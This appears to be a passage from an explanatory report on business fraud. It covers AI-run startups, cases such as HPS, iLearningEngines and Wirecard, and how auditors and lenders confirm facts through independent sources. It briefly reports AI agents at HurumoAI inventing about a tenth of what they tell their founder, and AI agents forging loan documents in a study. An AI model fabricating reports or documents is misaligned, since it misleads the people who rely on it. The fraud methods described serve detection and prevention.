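Red flags also become less useful when honest companies start to show them. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI in 2025 and staffed it with five AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks with some independence. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff says he was the only human there apart from an intern who worked there briefly. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes the company as an experiment in what such agents can and can't do.

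On paper, HurumoAI has much in common with a fabricated company. It is new, has hardly any human staff and has raised no money. A checker who searched for its management team would find invented people. The chief executive, Kyle, is an AI agent that had more than 300 LinkedIn connections before the site banned its account, having already banned the other agents.

Yet HurumoAI built a working product, Sloth Surf, which has an AI agent watch videos for people tempted to procrastinate, then emails them a summary. Ratliff says it has a decent number of users. The company operates and a known person is responsible for it, but its claims may be unreliable. Ratliff estimates that the agents make up about 10% of what they tell him. An honest founder who lets such agents answer a bank's questions could submit false information without knowing it.

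AI can also make an established business resemble a newly activated shelf company. Gil (2026) reports in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* that Skyfall AI planned to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and let AI run much of it. After such a purchase, a checker could see an old registration date, new owners and a shrinking staff. Unlike a shelf company, the business would have had paying customers before the sale, and would still have them afterwards if the takeover succeeded.

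Headcount is therefore becoming a less reliable sign that a company operates. For a company run by AI agents, it makes more sense to ask which outsiders use the product, who pays for it, and which human is responsible for the company. These questions won't always distinguish a two-month-old startup from a shell, since the startup may have few users and no revenue. But the founder can at least disclose that the staff are AI, as Ratliff did to everyone who applied for the internship.

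## How investors and lenders check companies, and how the checks were beaten

Investors and lenders can ask a company directly who uses its product and who pays for it. A company that wants their money will usually show them its books, contracts and customer list, which a shopper never sees. Even so, frauds have passed this closer scrutiny for years, and several large ones began before generative AI could have helped.

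### What investors and lenders ask for

A venture investor buys part of a young company in the hope that it will grow. The investor usually starts with a pitch deck, a short presentation of the founders' case, and then gets access to an online folder of documents. The folder includes accounts showing revenue, costs and cash, but a company raising its first few million dollars has seldom had them audited. Lawyers read the main contracts. The investor calls a few customers, normally ones the founder has suggested, and looks at usage data, such as how many people open the product each week. A background check covers the founders' past jobs, degrees and lawsuits. The investor may have to finish all this within weeks if others want the same deal.

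Lending against unpaid invoices involves more repetition. A telecom company that carries calls for a foreign network may wait two months for payment. The money it is owed is called a receivable, and a lender will advance part of it immediately. Before the first advance, the lender reviews the accounts and contracts and has somebody confirm a sample of invoices with the customers. After that, the borrower regularly sends a list of its unpaid invoices, and the lender works out how much it may borrow:

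borrowing limit = eligible invoices × advance rate

Suppose a borrower lists $100 million of invoices, and the lender excludes $20 million because they are too old or because one customer owes too much of the total. At an advance rate of 85%, the borrower can borrow up to $68 million against the remaining $80 million. As customers pay, new invoices replace the old ones, and accountants visit periodically to test the records. If half of the eligible invoices are invented, the limit is still $68 million, though the real ones support only $34 million.

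### $430 million lent against telecom invoices

HPS Investment Partners, a private credit firm, lends investors' money to companies. In September 2020 it began lending to companies linked to Bankim Brahmbhatt, the owner of Broadband Telecom and Bridgevoice. NDTV's *Indian-Origin CEO Hits BlackRock With "Breathtaking" $500-Million Fraud*, which retells Wall Street Journal reporting, puts the loans at $385 million in 2021 and about $430 million by August 2024. The French bank BNP Paribas financed nearly half of the lending. The collateral was money that large telecom companies supposedly owed to Brahmbhatt's firms.

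When the lending began, HPS hired the accounting firm Deloitte to contact a random selection of customers, and it later hired another firm, CBIZ, for annual audits. In July 2025, an HPS employee noticed that several of the customer email addresses used to verify invoices came from domains that imitated those of real telecom companies.

The lenders sued the following month, alleging that emails from imitation domains had confirmed more than $26 million of receivables (Nicholson, *BlackRock’s HPS Among Lenders Suing Telecom Exec for Alleged $500M Fraud*). One domain was belgacomics.com. The Belgian carrier BICS uses bics.com, but it was once called Belgacom International Carrier Services, so the false domain might have looked reasonable to someone who knew the industry.

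When HPS raised the problem, Brahmbhatt reportedly dismissed it and then stopped answering the phone. The lenders allege that his side sent their auditor more fabricated emails that same month. An HPS employee who visited the companies' offices in Garden City, New York, found them locked and empty. A review by CBIZ and the law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that every customer email the companies supplied to verify invoices over the previous two years was fraudulent, and that some contracts going back to 2018 were forged. A member of BICS's security staff confirmed in writing that the carrier had no connection to the emails sent in its name.

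If the review is right, checking every invoice through the supplied addresses would have found nothing, but one enquiry to a real customer could have exposed the scheme. Sample size matters more when a borrower mixes a few false invoices with genuine ones. If 5% are false, checking 20 at random through reliable contacts will find at least one false invoice about 64% of the time.

The loans also appeared to perform well. The lenders allege that the companies paid interest on earlier loans with new borrowing, and call this a "one-victim Ponzi scheme". On-time interest payments were therefore weak evidence that any customer was paying the companies.

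Eden, in *The $430 Million Email*, compares this arrangement with factoring, in which a finance firm buys a company's invoices. The firm, called a factor, tells the company's customers to pay the factor directly, so it can see whether the money comes from the customer's own account. Eden argues that the outside accountants in the HPS case only compared Brahmbhatt's invoices with contracts and emails that he had also supplied. Eden, who runs a company that sells software to factors, treats the allegations as proved. Neither accounting firm has commented publicly, and some of the receivables that Deloitte checked at the start may have been genuine. Factors are not especially strict in practice either. Eden estimates that only about 20% of them keep verifying invoices throughout a relationship, and that checking just 5–10% of the invoices is common.

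A background check on Brahmbhatt would probably have been reassuring. Wireless Estimator's *The great telecom invoice factoring illusion* describes him as a telecom engineer who founded his Bankai Group in 1989 and appeared in industry rankings. A website for Carriox, one of the affiliated finance companies, claimed the backing of Crestline Investors, an established investment firm, but no public filing or press release supports this, and Crestline declined to comment.

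Brahmbhatt disputes the fraud allegations, according to his lawyer (Republic World, 2025). The lenders are seeking more than $500 million, including from Brahmbhatt himself under a personal guarantee. Filings in a Delaware court froze the group's assets, and Brahmbhatt and his affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy. One affiliate estimated its liabilities at $500 million to $1 billion and its assets at less than $50,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Factoring-Firm Affiliate Files Chapter 11; Up to $1B Liabilities* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *US Probes Telecom Companies That Borrowed From BlackRock’s HPS* (2025) reported that federal prosecutors in Brooklyn were looking into at least two of the companies by November 2025. No criminal charge or civil judgment appears to have followed.

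The bankruptcy papers could also mislead a reader. They list the collateral for HPS's loan at $552,652,421, which is easy to mistake for a valuation but is exactly the amount of the debt. The lenders say that many of the receivables, and perhaps all of them, never existed.

### iLearningEngines and its customers

The emails in the HPS case imitated real customers, but prosecutors allege that iLearningEngines, a Maryland company selling AI software for training and education, made up most of its customers. On 17 April 2026 they unsealed a ten-count indictment against its founder and former chief executive, Harish Chidambaran, and its former finance chief, Farhan Naqvi. The charges include securities fraud, wire fraud and running a continuing financial crimes enterprise. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the men's lawyers did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

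The company had joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in April 2024 by merging with a special purpose acquisition company, a listed shell that raises money to buy a private business. It was valued at $1.4 billion after the merger, according to CFO Dive. It reported about $421 million in revenue for 2023, more than 1,000 corporate customers and 4.4 million licensed users. Prosecutors allege that at least 90% of the revenue was fabricated, according to the law firm Debevoise's analysis, *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026).

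Many of iLearningEngines' alleged customers were shell companies belonging to employees, relatives and associates. Others belonged to friends who had agreed to sign fake contracts for money or the prospect of business. One customer, which prosecutors call Entity 2, had supposedly agreed to pay $50 million a year. A prospective investor looked for it, found "no trace", and told iLearningEngines that this was a red flag.

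That was a good check, because a company able to spend $50 million a year on training software should be easy to find. But the investor also told iLearningEngines what information was missing, which gave the company a chance to supply it. Prosecutors allege that the two executives then worked to create information about Entity 2 for other investors, and that Naqvi told one of those investors that Entity 2 was among iLearningEngines' three biggest customers.

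### Money sent in a circle

Sham customers also seemed to pay. Prosecutors allege that iLearningEngines repeatedly sent money from investors and lenders to its supposed customers, which sent it back as payment for licences. This is called round-tripping.

Suppose a company sends $10 million to a friend's firm and records it as a payment for services. The firm sends the money back and calls it a licence fee. The company has no more cash than before, but it can report $10 million in sales and produce a genuine bank statement showing that a customer paid. If the same money goes round ten times in a year, reported sales reach $100 million.

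Software that looks for forgeries won't help with this bank statement, because nobody has altered it. The bank knows that the money arrived, but it may not know why. An investor also has to check whether the firms that receive the company's outgoing payments are connected to its customers.

Yona's *iLying* says iLearningEngines moved more than $144 million in this way, but 90% of its reported revenue for 2023 alone is about $379 million. If both figures are roughly right, no payment was made for most of the invented sales, not even a circular one. An investor who compared sales with cash received would presumably have seen a large gap, although the company might have attributed it to slow-paying customers or rapid growth.

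Prosecutors say the executives also deceived the auditor by saying that iLearningEngines had no access to one customer's financial statements, when the executives controlled that customer.

In August 2024, Hindenburg Research, a firm that bet on share prices falling, publicly accused the company of inventing most of its revenue. The shares lost more than half their value. Prosecutors allege that the executives responded by giving lenders false information in calls and meetings, sending one lender a false contract confirmation, and arranging more circular payments. The company filed for bankruptcy in December 2024 and later went into liquidation, with more than $50 million in unpaid liabilities.

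The allegations remain unproved. On 27 March 2026, Chidambaran's law firm, Miller & Chevalier (2026), announced that a federal court had dismissed an investor class action against the defendants, with no option to refile. The court found that the investors had not alleged enough to support their claims of misleading statements, intent, or resulting losses. The ruling concerned what the investors alleged in their complaint, so it does not establish that the customers were real. Prosecutors unsealed the criminal case three weeks after the announcement.

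Circular payments, or round-tripping, can involve real customers. In *Executives Of Data Intelligence And Mobile Advertising Companies Charged*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accuses two former executives of the data company Near Intelligence of a round-tripping scheme with the chief executive of MobileFuse, a private advertising company. If the allegation is true, an investor who found MobileFuse's number independently and asked for the chief executive would have reached a participant in the scheme.

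### Accounts and growth figures

Gökçe Güven, the founder of Kalder, a New York startup that offered software for running customer reward programmes, allegedly got past investors' review of the company's accounts by keeping two sets. According to *Startup CEO Charged With Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, an outside accounting firm prepared the accurate set for internal use, while investors received the inflated one. The pitch deck reported $1.2 million in annual recurring revenue (income from continuing subscriptions).

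The deck also counted 26 brands as "using Kalder" and another 53 as using a free version. Prosecutors say that some had only short trials, usually at a steep discount, and others had no agreement at all. Güven raised about $7 million from more than a dozen investors, an average of not much over half a million dollars each. Few investors would call 79 brands for a stake of that size, though the BBC contacted all 42 of Madbird's supposed clients for a news story. Calling a few brands at random might have raised doubts. The current charges, dated January 2026, also include visa fraud. Prosecutors allege that Güven signed reference letters for a visa application in the names of business executives without their knowledge.

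The social media company IRL allegedly beat a check on its growth. In 2021 it raised $170 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion. Its founder, Abraham Shafi, told investors that the company spent only $50,000 a month on paid advertising and that new users were not "incentivized or paid", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Silicon Valley CEO Charged with Fraud and Obstruction of Justice*. Prosecutors say that Shafi had spent millions on advertisements that rewarded people in other apps for downloading IRL. Shortly before the funding round, he asked the advertising vendor for a "big burst" over a few days.

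Investors asked about paid advertising, but they could not find the cost in IRL's ledger because, prosecutors allege, Shafi had the vendor bill a third-party firm. An outside service that estimates app downloads might well have confirmed the growth, since people really had installed the app. Investors needed to know why people had installed it, and the advertising vendor knew. A grand jury indicted Shafi in August 2025 for fraud and obstruction of justice. Going by the published charges, both his case and Güven's rest on allegations.

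Investors who buy an entire company can't be sure its figures are reliable either. In *Senior Executives Of Telecom Company Charged In Accounting Fraud Scheme*, the same New York prosecutors accuse two former Mobileum executives of deceiving an investment firm that bought the company for $915 million.

### Where the evidence came from

In the four most detailed cases, the alleged fraudster controlled the evidence that the investor or lender trusted.

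| Case | Signal trusted | Who allegedly controlled it | What exposed or contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS loans | Customers' emails confirming invoices | Brahmbhatt's companies | An employee noticed the domains, and BICS disowned the emails |
| iLearningEngines | Contracts, named customers and incoming payments | The two executives and their associates | An investor could not find a customer; later, a short-seller published a report |
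| Kalder | Revenue figures and list of brands | The founder | The accounting firm's figures and the brands' actual agreements |
| IRL | User growth and advertising costs | The founder | The advertising vendor's real bills |

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Investors in honest startups also read accounts the company supplies and call customers the founder suggests. Since nearly everyone does this, these practices would appear in nearly every fraud even if they made no difference. The cases also leave out frauds that the same checks stopped before anyone handed over money.

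Checks that went beyond the material a company had supplied were more informative. BICS knew at once that the emails were false, and the investor who searched for Entity 2 found a problem before Hindenburg published anything.

Checkers need sources independent of the company, but they also have to use those sources to answer the right question. Several of iLearningEngines' alleged customers were legal entities with real people behind them, so a checker could have found one in a company register and still reached a friend of the executives. Third-party download data would also have supported IRL's story.

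Even that check gives a lender little protection if the loan officer reviewing the documents helped to produce them. The IRS's *Local banker indicted for bank fraud conspiracy involving millions* describes a loan officer who allegedly helped prepare applications containing false information, with fake equipment invoices, tax returns and bank statements.

### How much AI mattered

None of these schemes needed generative AI. They allegedly used imitation domains, forged signatures, a second set of accounts and cooperative friends. Most also began before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The lenders date the alleged fraud against HPS to 2018 or earlier, and prosecutors date the one at iLearningEngines to January 2019. The Daily Hodl's *Houston Man Orchestrates $40,000,000 Bank Fraud Scheme* (2026) reports that Bun Khath admitted taking part from 2016 to 2021 in a scheme that used shell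 companies and fake invoices, tax returns and bank statements. The scheme laundered at least $40 million.

Debevoise likewise calls the conduct charged in the iLearningEngines case conventional accounting and securities fraud. AI served as a selling point, and prosecutors said the defendants had exploited "investor excitement over the AI boom".

All this suggests that the main weakness is checkers' incentives and haste. HPS had taken the riskiest part of the financing in the hope of double-digit returns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Credit Fraud Fears Loom After BlackRock’s HPS Zeros Out Bad Loan* (2025). Eden points out that the firm administering the collateral earned a flat fee whether or not the loan was repaid. Hindenburg, which could profit from finding a fraud, looked for one.

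HPS's failure to find the false domains seems to have had more to do with incentives than haste. HPS had almost five years to look and, with hundreds of millions of dollars at risk, a strong incentive to do so. But Eden argues that the work was divided among firms that would not bear the loss, and that people stop scrutinising a borrower once the first few hundred invoices have gone through. This plausibly explains how a sophisticated lender could miss something so simple. Software that compared each email address with the customer's official domain could have caught the mismatch in 2020, without any AI.

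Other alleged frauds have also surprised large professional lenders. The car-parts group First Brands collapsed owing more than $10 billion, with over $2 billion reportedly missing. Fortune (2025) reported that executives at the investment bank Jefferies said they learned of the fraud allegations when everyone else did. Eden also cites a British lender, MFS, that allegedly pledged the same properties to several banks at once. Visiting such a property would show that it exists, but not that it had been pledged to other banks.

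Court cases are a poor guide to what fraudsters are doing now. The iLearningEngines indictment came more than seven years after the scheme allegedly began. At that pace, a scheme that began in 2024 with customers invented by AI might not reach court until around 2031. The cases of 2025 and 2026 therefore show that large frauds were possible without AI, but they are weak evidence of how many fraudsters use it today.

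The opposing view is that AI makes forgery cheaper, which lets many more people attempt such schemes and makes smaller sums worth stealing. The saving would hardly affect the decision to attempt a very large fraud. Someone trying to borrow $430 million could spend $1 million on forged contracts and false correspondence, which is less than a quarter of 1% of the loan.

AI could make it profitable to invent the customers, contracts and emails needed to get a $50,000 advance on invoices, even when having a person invent them would lose money. This is the same effect as in the earlier example, where AI produces a $700 fake for $20.

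There is good evidence that the tools can do this work, including the loan documents that AI agents forged for Ren and colleagues. An AI website builder could also now quickly produce the information that Entity 2 lacked. But nobody appears to have counted how many small lenders have lost money to invented customers, or checked whether the number has risen since 2022.

AI might also replace some accomplices. Prosecutors refer to five unnamed co-conspirators at iLearningEngines, and each person who knows about a fraud is a potential witness. A language model can write as ten different customers and keep their stories consistent for years without adding a witness. AI helps less with moving money. Chidambaran allegedly had employees and relatives open bank accounts for fictional customers, and a circular payment still requires real cash and an account at each end.

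Incentives and routine therefore seem the better explanation for the large cases known so far. AI is likely to matter most for small loans, and small lenders also have the least to spend on checking. A lender that charges 3% on a $50,000 advance earns $1,500 before its own costs, so a $250 investigation would take a sixth of that.

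## Confirming facts through sources the company does not control

Independent confirmation means getting a fact from whoever holds it, through a channel that the company did not supply. A lender that cannot afford a $250 investigation can usually still do this by phone. In the HPS case, one enquiry to a real customer could have exposed the scheme, as long as the lender had found the customer's contact details itself. A request meant for a real bank may go straight to the fraudster if the address is wrong, and even the right address is little help if the person who answers is part of the scheme.

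### How auditors confirm a balance

Auditors have long used confirmation, and their mistakes show how it fails. Auditors in the United States have had to routinely confirm customers' debts since 1939, after the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have invented some of the debts customers owed it.

The current rule, PCAOB's *AS 2310*, comes from the body that oversees the auditors of US-listed companies and covers financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. For significant balances of cash and customers' debts, it generally expects the auditor to ask the outside party or look directly at that party's records. A confirmation goes like this:

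1. The auditor, not the company, chooses which balances to confirm.
2. The auditor identifies someone who knows the answer and makes sure the address is right.
3. The auditor sends the request directly to that person.
4. The reply comes directly back. If it goes to the company instead, the auditor asks the sender to send it again. A spoken answer alone counts as no reply.
5. The auditor looks for signs of interception, such as a reply from a different address or one without a signature.
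6. If no reliable reply arrives, the auditor looks for other evidence, for example by viewing the balance on the bank's own secure website or matching later payments to invoices.

A request that leaves the balance blank for the recipient to fill in is more reliable, because nobody can just sign a figure that the company has suggested. However, it gets fewer replies. A "negative" request asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees, so an invented customer would appear to agree. Under the standard, negative requests are not sufficient on their own.

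A bank confirmation usually involves a small fee and a wait. Confirmations from customers are harder to get. PCAOB (2023), explaining the standard, notes that few customers reply in healthcare and utilities, and that some large retailers and defence contractors refuse as a matter of policy. *A summary of research and enforcement release evidence* (Janvrin, 2008) found that confirmations can be good evidence that a customer's debt exists, but that low response rates and respondents' errors limit their usefulness. Because real customers often don't reply, an unanswered request is weak evidence of fraud.

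### Forged and diverted confirmations

According to the US futures regulator (CFTC, 2013), Russell Wasendorf, the owner of the commodities broker Peregrine Financial Group, got around the process by diverting the auditor's request for bank confirmation to a post office box he secretly controlled. The auditor had let Peregrine's accounting staff prepare the request and name the recipient, and she posted it in the envelope they gave her. Wasendorf then forged a bank employee's signature on the reply. Peregrine's 2011 accounts overstated its position by more than $215 million.

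Auditors seem to have often been careless about addresses. *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing* (Kahn, 2020) quotes Brian Fox, a former auditor, as saying, "I never checked a mailing address or fax or an email." Fox has an interest in this argument because he founded Confirmation, a network that carries requests electronically to the authorised person at each bank. But Kahn also reports that Peregrine's fraud was discovered through use of the network.

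The Italian dairy group Parmalat collapsed in 2003 over a bank account that did not exist. *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's summary of its complaint, says that Bonlat, a Cayman Islands subsidiary, claimed to hold €3.95 billion at Bank of America in New York. Bonlat's auditors, Grant Thornton, relied on a forged confirmation when they certified its accounts. Kahn reports that Parmalat had given the auditors the address of one of its own lawyers.

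The forged document was dated 6 March 2003. In December, under pressure from Italy's market regulator, Grant Thornton asked the bank again. On 17 December the New York branch replied that Bonlat had no account there, according to *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?*.

Generative AI makes it easier to forge a convincing letter from a bank, but this doesn't help the forger if the auditor sends the request to the bank's real confirmation office and accepts a reply only from there.

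### Wirecard and the trustee

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported large revenues from partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, and said much of the money was in trust accounts. Its auditor, EY, asked the trustee about the money.

The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that the trustee Citadelle sent a confirmation that did not cover the trust money. Wirecard's head of accounting assured EY that a second one would follow, because two departments at the trustee handled such requests. Citadelle confirmed €150 million the same day, in an email to Wirecard. AS 2310, a later standard for US audits, requires the auditor to get such replies directly. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager and the main prosecution witness, told a Munich court that he had forged Citadelle's confirmations in later years.

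Wirecard next said it had up to €1 billion at OCBC Bank in Singapore. The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports that from 2016 to 2018 EY did not check this directly with the bank and relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had such an account with it. In Accounting Today's *Wirecard ‘criminals’ duped us, says EY auditor*, EY partner Christian Orth said that relying on the trustees had complied with auditing rules. Even so, the bank was the source of record, and the trustee was only a go-between.

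Another accounting firm, KPMG, examined the business for Wirecard's supervisory board. KPMG's *Report on the independent special investigation* (2020) found the partner firms in their countries' company registers. But KPMG received only the trustee's confirmations, and no bank statements, for about €1 billion of payments into the trust accounts between 2016 and 2018. Almost every document was an electronic copy that KPMG could not authenticate.

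KPMG also saw letters dated 16 and 17 March 2020 from two banks, confirming the balances at the end of 2019. It declined to rely on them until the banks' own neutral confirmation offices had replied. The pandemic had delayed those replies. An official later said, according to Inquirer's *Officials*, that at least two junior branch employees at two large Philippine banks had issued bogus certificates. According to Inquirer's *Ex-DOTr exec, others face raps in Wirecard scam*, investigators said that one certificate was dated 17 March, when a lockdown had closed the banks.

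EY also asked Wirecard to prove that the accounts existed by transferring €440 million out of them in four instalments. This is a good test because a company with forged bank letters still cannot transfer money it does not have. Wirecard kept delaying the transfers. When EY interviewed the banks' top managers, the managers said the certificates were spurious, and Wirecard collapsed that June with €1.9 billion missing.

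EY argued that "even the most robust audit procedures may not uncover this kind of fraud". That is fair for the Philippine certificates, which came from real bank employees, but unconvincing for Singapore, where a single letter to OCBC would apparently have been enough to uncover the fraud. The former chief executive, Markus Braun, denies guilt and says the partner business was real and others stole the profits. In September 2026 the presiding judge said the court had found no sign that the business existed, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports that the verdict is due on 14 January 2027.

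Reaching the right office within a bank also mattered at Longtop Financial Technologies, a Chinese software company. Going Concern's *Based on This Letter, You May Get the Impression That Deloitte Staff* reprints Deloitte's 2011 resignation letter. Deloitte had visited some of the banks to follow up earlier confirmations, and staff there said the replies were false. It then began a second round, apparently through the banks' headquarters instead of local branches, according to RealClearMarkets' *Chinese Frauds Fooled Even Big Investors* (2011). Within hours, Longtop's officials were seizing the paperwork and telling banks that Deloitte was not the company's auditor. A few days later, the chairman admitted to Deloitte that there had been fake revenue and fake cash.

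### When the right person lies

A properly run confirmation can still fail if the person replying is willing to lie. SEC (2007) describes confirmation letters sent to suppliers of U.S. Foodservice, an American food distributor that earned promotional payments from them. The suppliers were real companies, and the letters told recipients to reply directly to the auditors. Employees and agents of the suppliers allegedly signed the letters knowing that the amounts were too high, sometimes by more than 100%. U.S. Foodservice had pressured some of them and given others private letters saying that they did not owe the money. The SEC brought actions against 30 people.

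For this reason, AS 2310 tells auditors to consider whether the person replying has a motive to mislead. A supplier's finance department is probably a better choice than the salesperson who depends on the account. The scheme also depended on dozens of people, any of whom could have refused. They signed statements that the regulator could later use against them.

### Ten customers, three calls

A corporate buyer can borrow the auditor's method. Suppose a packaging supplier claims ten customers, and the buyer has time to contact three.

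1. The buyer gets the full list first, so that the supplier cannot tailor it to the draw.
2. The buyer draws three names at random. If the supplier chose them, the check would be worth very little.
3. The buyer finds each customer's switchboard without using the supplier's documents, for example from an old invoice, a trade association, or a website whose address it already knows. A number from an AI assistant's answer needs tracing to its origin, since it may come from a planted page.
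4. The buyer asks for the purchasing or accounts department and puts an open question, such as who supplies the firm's packaging. "Do you buy from this company?" gives away the answer.

Suppose that four of the ten customers are invented, and that the buyer will recognise an invented one when trying to contact it. Of the 120 ways to draw three names from ten, 20 contain only real customers, so the chance of catching the supplier is 1 − 20/120, or about 83%.

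| Invented customers among ten | Two contacted | Three contacted | Five contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 38% | 53% | 78% |
| 4 | 67% | 83% | 98% |

Calling three randomly chosen customers is a good way to catch a supplier that has invented much of its business, but it can easily miss one that has added a single famous name. A buyer who cares about one particular customer should call that customer rather than rely on the random selection to include it.

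The 83% also assumes that nobody falsely vouches for the supplier. If each invented customer has an even chance of having a friend who will vouch for it, the figure falls to about 50%. Replacing customers who don't respond also weakens the test, because invented customers are the least likely to answer. If a known manufacturer says it never discusses suppliers, the buyer can reasonably draw another name. If the buyer can find no trace of the customer, the supplier needs to explain why.

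The calls might take a morning. An honest supplier may have confidentiality agreements with its customers. If so, it can ask them to expect an enquiry, but the buyer should still choose which customers to call and find their phone numbers.

### Records straight from the source

The checker can sometimes look at the holder's own records instead of asking someone to confirm a figure. The PCAOB considers this at least as persuasive as a confirmation, because the auditor sees the information first-hand. It also prevents the applicant from altering the file before it reaches the checker.

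Lenders usually get bank data through open banking. The owner logs in on the bank's own website and approves read-only access, and the bank sends the transactions to a licensed data firm, which passes them to the lender. Once set up, this is cheap enough to use for every application. The data prove that the account exists and that the payments happened, but not why anyone paid. The company may also have left out another account with large debts.

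In the United States, a lender can get a transcript of a company's tax returns directly from the tax authority if the company signs a form allowing it. The transcript proves only what the company reported, which may be false, but inventing profit is expensive. At the federal rate of 21%, a company that reports $1 million of fake profit owes $210,000 in tax. It might file the return and never pay, so the lender should also ask for the record of payments.

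Payroll records are also hard to fake. A firm that claims 40 employees should have wages and payroll taxes leaving its account every month, and a lender can compare the firm's bank data with a report from the payroll provider. A fraudster can put invented employees on the payroll and recover most of their wages, but needs an identity and a bank account for each one and loses the money paid in tax.

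The United States makes many details of sea cargo imports public, and data firms sell searchable versions. The tile importer from the earlier example should appear in them as the recipient of containers of tiles. But the records omit air and lorry freight, companies can ask to keep their names confidential, and an honest small importer may not appear because the paperwork names its freight agent instead. Customs data are therefore more useful for supporting a claim than for refuting one, though the support is limited because the shipper provides the cargo description.

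Since 2019, Italy has required most businesses to send invoices to each other through the tax agency's exchange system. The seller uploads a structured file, and the system checks its format and tax numbers before delivering it to the customer. An invoice that bypasses the system does not count as issued. A lender that gets the record from the system, with the borrower's permission, knows when the seller sent the invoice and that the same file went to a customer with a valid tax number.

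However, the tax agency doesn't check that any goods arrived, and a business customer doesn't have to approve the invoice. A fraudster could therefore bill a real company that owes nothing. Unless that company was an accomplice, it might complain when it found the invoice in its own tax records, a risk the fraudster would not face with an emailed PDF.

### When the money is real but the trade is not

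All of these records can be genuine even if the company does no real business. If two friends' firms pass money in a circle, as prosecutors allege happened at iLearningEngines, the bank will truthfully confirm every payment.

A lender with bank data can look for outgoing payments that match incoming ones a few days earlier or later, especially if a handful of firms account for nearly all of both. Checking for routine expenses is more revealing. A distributor with $10 million in sales should be paying manufacturers, hauliers, a landlord, employees and the tax office. A company can create turnover by circulating the same money, but paying these expenses would use that money up.

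The checker can also trace the company's transactions through to the end customer. KPMG found the balance confirmations from Wirecard's partners insufficient because they covered only Wirecard's dealings with the partner. It wanted to trace the card payments back to the shops and their customers. For a company that sells goods, this might mean asking the haulier whether it delivered the goods and the customer's warehouse staff whether they have them.

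### Going to look

An unannounced visit during working hours can show whether anyone works at an address. An HPS employee who went to the borrower's offices found them locked and empty. Reporters investigating Wirecard's Asian business found that it had used the homes and offices of unsuspecting Filipinos for some of its bank correspondence, according to Inquirer. A local visit takes half a day. For a distant factory, inspection firms commonly charge a few hundred dollars a day, which is reasonable only for a large order.

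A fabricator can rent an office and hire a receptionist for a scheduled visit, but keeping the place staffed every other day is much harder. The visitor should therefore choose the time, talk to neighbours and the landlord, and look for things the claimed business would need, such as fuel receipts and a mechanic for a haulier. A fraudster may also show the visitor somebody else's factory, so the visitor should ask to see the lease and confirm it with the landlord.

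Companies have long found ways to trick stock counts. In the American salad oil scandal of 1963, inspectors dipped a New Jersey company's tanks and found oil, but the tanks held mostly water with oil floating on top. A careful counter checks that some listed items are on the shelves and that some shelved items are on the list, and opens some of the boxes. If the company has several warehouses, counters should visit them all on the same day so that the company can't move goods from one to the next. The count still does not show whether the company has already pledged the stock to another lender.

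Satellite images can help check a company's claims about a site for less than the cost of travelling there. The European Space Agency's free images go back to 2015, at a resolution of about ten metres, which is enough to tell a large factory from a field. If a manufacturer claims to have worked on a site since 2017, but the site was farmland in 2022, the claim is false. The images do not show whose factory it is. The checker should download them directly from the agency, because AI can fabricate satellite images too.

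Test purchases show how a company operates from the customer's side. In January 2020 the short seller Muddy Waters circulated an anonymous report which concluded that the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee was inflating its sales. The report drew on more than 25,000 receipts and on observations by more than 1,500 people sent to watch Luckin's shops. Luckin later admitted to about 2.2 billion yuan of fabricated transactions. Few checkers can afford an investigation of that size, but a buyer can place two small orders a week apart under an ordinary name and see whether the goods arrive, who ships them, and whether the order numbers suggest a busy firm. However, sellers can skip order numbers, and a seller that ships one parcel may still be lying about who it is, as the cap shops were.

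Photographs that the company sends can't replace independent checks. Checkers used to ask for a picture of the warehouse with that day's newspaper in the frame, but an image generator can now add the newspaper. A live video tour is somewhat better if the checker directs the camera ("open the third box on the left"), because the company cannot prepare for every request. A picture taken by the checker's own inspector is better still.

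### Video calls, call-backs and meetings

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message asking for a confidential transaction. It appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million ($25 million), and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

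Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had made the footage in advance from public videos of the staff. The Arup case is therefore good evidence that a familiar face on a screen can overcome justified suspicion, but weaker evidence that fakes can hold a conversation. However, live face-swapping and voice-cloning tools exist and have improved a lot since then.

There is little reason to think that people will notice a faked face on a live call. Most people failed the Which? test of AI-made videos even though they could examine the recordings, and a live call is probably no easier, because the picture is compressed and there is pressure to be polite. People are often advised to ask the other person to turn sideways or pass a hand across their face, because these movements distorted the picture in older face-swapping software. Distortion is a good reason to stop, but its absence is weak reassurance,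 and becomes weaker with each new generation of tools. Detection software performs poorly on video from unfamiliar tools, as it does on documents.

Ruling out a deepfake on a video call also doesn't prove that an unfamiliar company is real. The checker doesn't know what the real finance director looks like, so a fraudster can show their own face and give an invented name. At Madbird, somebody joined a Zoom meeting as a colleague who did not exist, without using AI.

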